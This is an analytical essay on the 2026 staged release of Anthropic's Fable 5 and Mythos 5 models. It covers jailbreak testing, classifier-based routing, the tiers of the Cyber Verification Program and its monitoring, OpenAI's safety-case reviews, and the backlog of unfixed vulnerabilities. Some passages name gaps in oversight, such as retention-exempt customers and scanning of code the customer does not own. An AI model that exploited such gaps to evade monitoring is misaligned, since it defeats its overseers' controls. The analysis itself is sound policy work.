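Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public on 9 June, alongside Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Biologists must have experienced it far more often, because Anthropic diverted most biology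 requests. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity blocks.

In over 1,000 hours of trying, outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for almost any request. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic believes nobody can rule out such methods completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before attackers use them widely.

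In April, Anthropic said it hoped to release models this capable to all users once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". On 22 May it wrote that no company had such safeguards, and on 2 June that it had not yet developed them. A week later it declared Fable's safeguards robust enough. The work may have been nearly finished in May, but the condition included no numerical threshold, so outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had met it.

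After the launch, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. Anthropic later redeployed both and, with the government's approval, restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. OpenAI could not have suspended access to GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they again share the same underlying model, and Mythos is available only to vetted security and life science users.

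### How Anthropic vets security users

At first Anthropic selected the organisations itself. In October it merged Glasswing with an existing application scheme, as Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all of which now include Mythos:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target time for a decision |
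|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic first verifies the applicant's identity. An individual needs a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. A company that wants Red Team access must also confirm that it runs background checks and show evidence of experience, such as professional certificates or an edited report of an earlier test.

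The US government takes part in reviewing new applicants for the Specialized level. Existing Glasswing members moved into that level without a new review for current models. According to the October text of *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the model or a government could compel access to it. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or the police.

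By default, approved users may work only on their own organisation's systems and on independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it sells, and its customers may not prompt the model themselves. At every level Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

Anthropic then monitors use. By default it keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days, and employees review suspicious cases that an automated system flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Organisations must also replace their API keys (the codes that give software access to the model) at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. Some customers are exempt from data retention, so if Anthropic suspects one of them, it has no stored conversations to search. It plans to close this gap with automated monitoring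 of records that stay on the customer's systems.

These checks are much stricter than a login and a credit card, but they can't exclude a qualified tester who turns criminal. The risk grows with the number of users. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the most advanced tools. If 300,000 organisations each had ten approved users, and one user in 100,000 intended harm, 30 malicious users would have access.

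Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a safer option that the company introduced in August. Business customers can have Mythos scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it for an exploit. A dishonest customer could still use the list to find where to attack. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but a customer could try to scan open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. The protection therefore depends partly on Anthropic noticing whose code it is.

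### OpenAI's access programme and internal reviews

OpenAI had a similar arrangement by June. The company gave unrestricted access to its models for security work only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners, according to Axios. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model. In November, it introduced a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber.

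OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews it using a safety case, a written argument from evidence that the step is safe enough. While staff use the model, OpenAI tests and closely monitors its behaviour. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools, and most other internal and external use.

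OpenAI uses its reviews to decide whether a model is ready for a larger group, while both companies use their access programmes to decide whether a user may have a more dangerous version. A company needs to make both kinds of decision. Staff use can reveal faults in the model but is a poor test of misuse, because employees have little reason to run scams or hack hospitals with it. The last review is the most uncertain because the first real evidence about misuse comes from outsiders.

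### What the delay bought

The clearest gains are in software that Glasswing partners maintain themselves. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Most partners have not published how many they fixed.

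Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans such projects itself and publishes a ledger of some of the results. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures, and Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck analysed the ledger of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports Garrity's count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers:

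| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, including those fixed | 1,596 | 5,083 |
| Marked fixed | 97 | 217 |
| Share of reported flaws marked fixed | 6% | 4% |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had barely begun. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The first reason no longer explains the backlog from May, because the 90 days have passed for those reports, yet the ledger gained only 120 fixes in more than five months.

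VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November. At that rate, clearing the 4,866 open reports would take almost 50 years. The real rate is surely higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger in irregular batches and roughly half of the valid entries are less than two months old. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck's criticism is therefore convincing for open-source software but doesn't cover the whole project.

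Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared, but it had acknowledged the backlog a month earlier in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it lacked people to check the rest. It therefore launched a scanner that maintainers can request for their own projects. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything.

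This moves the checking to people who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a verdict. That is far below the 94.2% of findings that Anthropic says are real, although one project is a small sample.

VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers had a comparable model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

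Paid staff seem to matter more for fixing flaws than access to the strongest model. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, nearly ten times the ledger's total after seven months. Anthropic has supported open-source security mostly with credits for its own models, including a $35 million fund in August, and has also donated $4 million. Credits can pay for a model to draft fixes, but not for the time volunteers need to check them.

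### Who gets the head start

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A bank in the first group given access could search its systems for flaws months before a smaller competitor could. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in who gets access, since early partners may build their security work around its models and stay as customers.

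The inequality is smaller than it appears from the list of partners, because many organisations run the same software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a village clinic that uses it benefits even without access to Mythos. But no partner will look for flaws in the booking system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic. Since October, that programmer has been able to apply for Defense access, provided Anthropic can verify who they are and what they do.

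As long as access is limited, somebody has to choose who gets it, and public criteria are an improvement on invitations. Anthropic still reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion". Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but the programme's published rules don't mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. The US government's role in the top level adds a check on Anthropic, but does little to reassure a foreign electricity company that depends on Washington's approval. Figures on applications and refusals, by country and type of organisation, would let outsiders see whether Anthropic favours large American customers.

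### What security experts will not reveal

Anthropic learned from a limited release to about 50 partners that, with a model this capable, flaws were reported faster than people could fix them. Laboratory tests could not have shown this so clearly. Anthropic responded by shifting its support from finding flaws towards fixing them, so the release achieved the main purpose of iterative deployment without exposing the public to the unrestricted model.

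Security teams mostly write to a model about code. They are unlikely to ask it whether their colleagues are spying on them or to talk to it for hours about being lonely, so two months of Glasswing could provide little evidence on whether the model flatters users or encourages delusions. Some business customers also tried Fable 5 before its launch, but the tests Anthropic describes involved programming, finance and similar work. Harms that depend on a vulnerable user would mostly have appeared only after 9 June, when everyone could use Fable 5.

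A small group of honest experts also can't show how criminals would use a model. Most of the scammers in Cambodia needed translation and affectionate messages, which Fable's classifiers for hacking and biology would not block. Anthropic could have added a second limited trial, for example with a few thousand ordinary subscribers who agreed to let it study their long conversations. This would have been useful even after a flawless Glasswing, because it would have tested for different harms.

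### The limit set by open-weight models

The best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by some months. Once an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an identity check, a classifier or a 30-day record. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced a "Critical" rating for its Astra model only three months later, though it kept the model on its own computers.

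Withholding a model therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how much they repair in that time. If open-weight models were six months behind, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared in October. Defenders who needed three months to fix a flaw and get users to install the update would have finished well before then, but if they needed a year, attackers could have found the same flaw while most computers still had it. In early November, Anthropic's ledger listed 4,866 reported flaws without a recorded fix, and the company had more than 30,000 further findings it had not yet made public.

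OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a brief "defender's window". The window can reopen because each new closed model finds flaws that older ones missed. In Anthropic's test of how well models rediscover known flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and its predecessor 78.3%. Defenders who always have the newest model could stay several months ahead of attackers who rely on downloadable models. Anthropic also tries to lengthen the lead by stopping rivals from using distillation to catch up.
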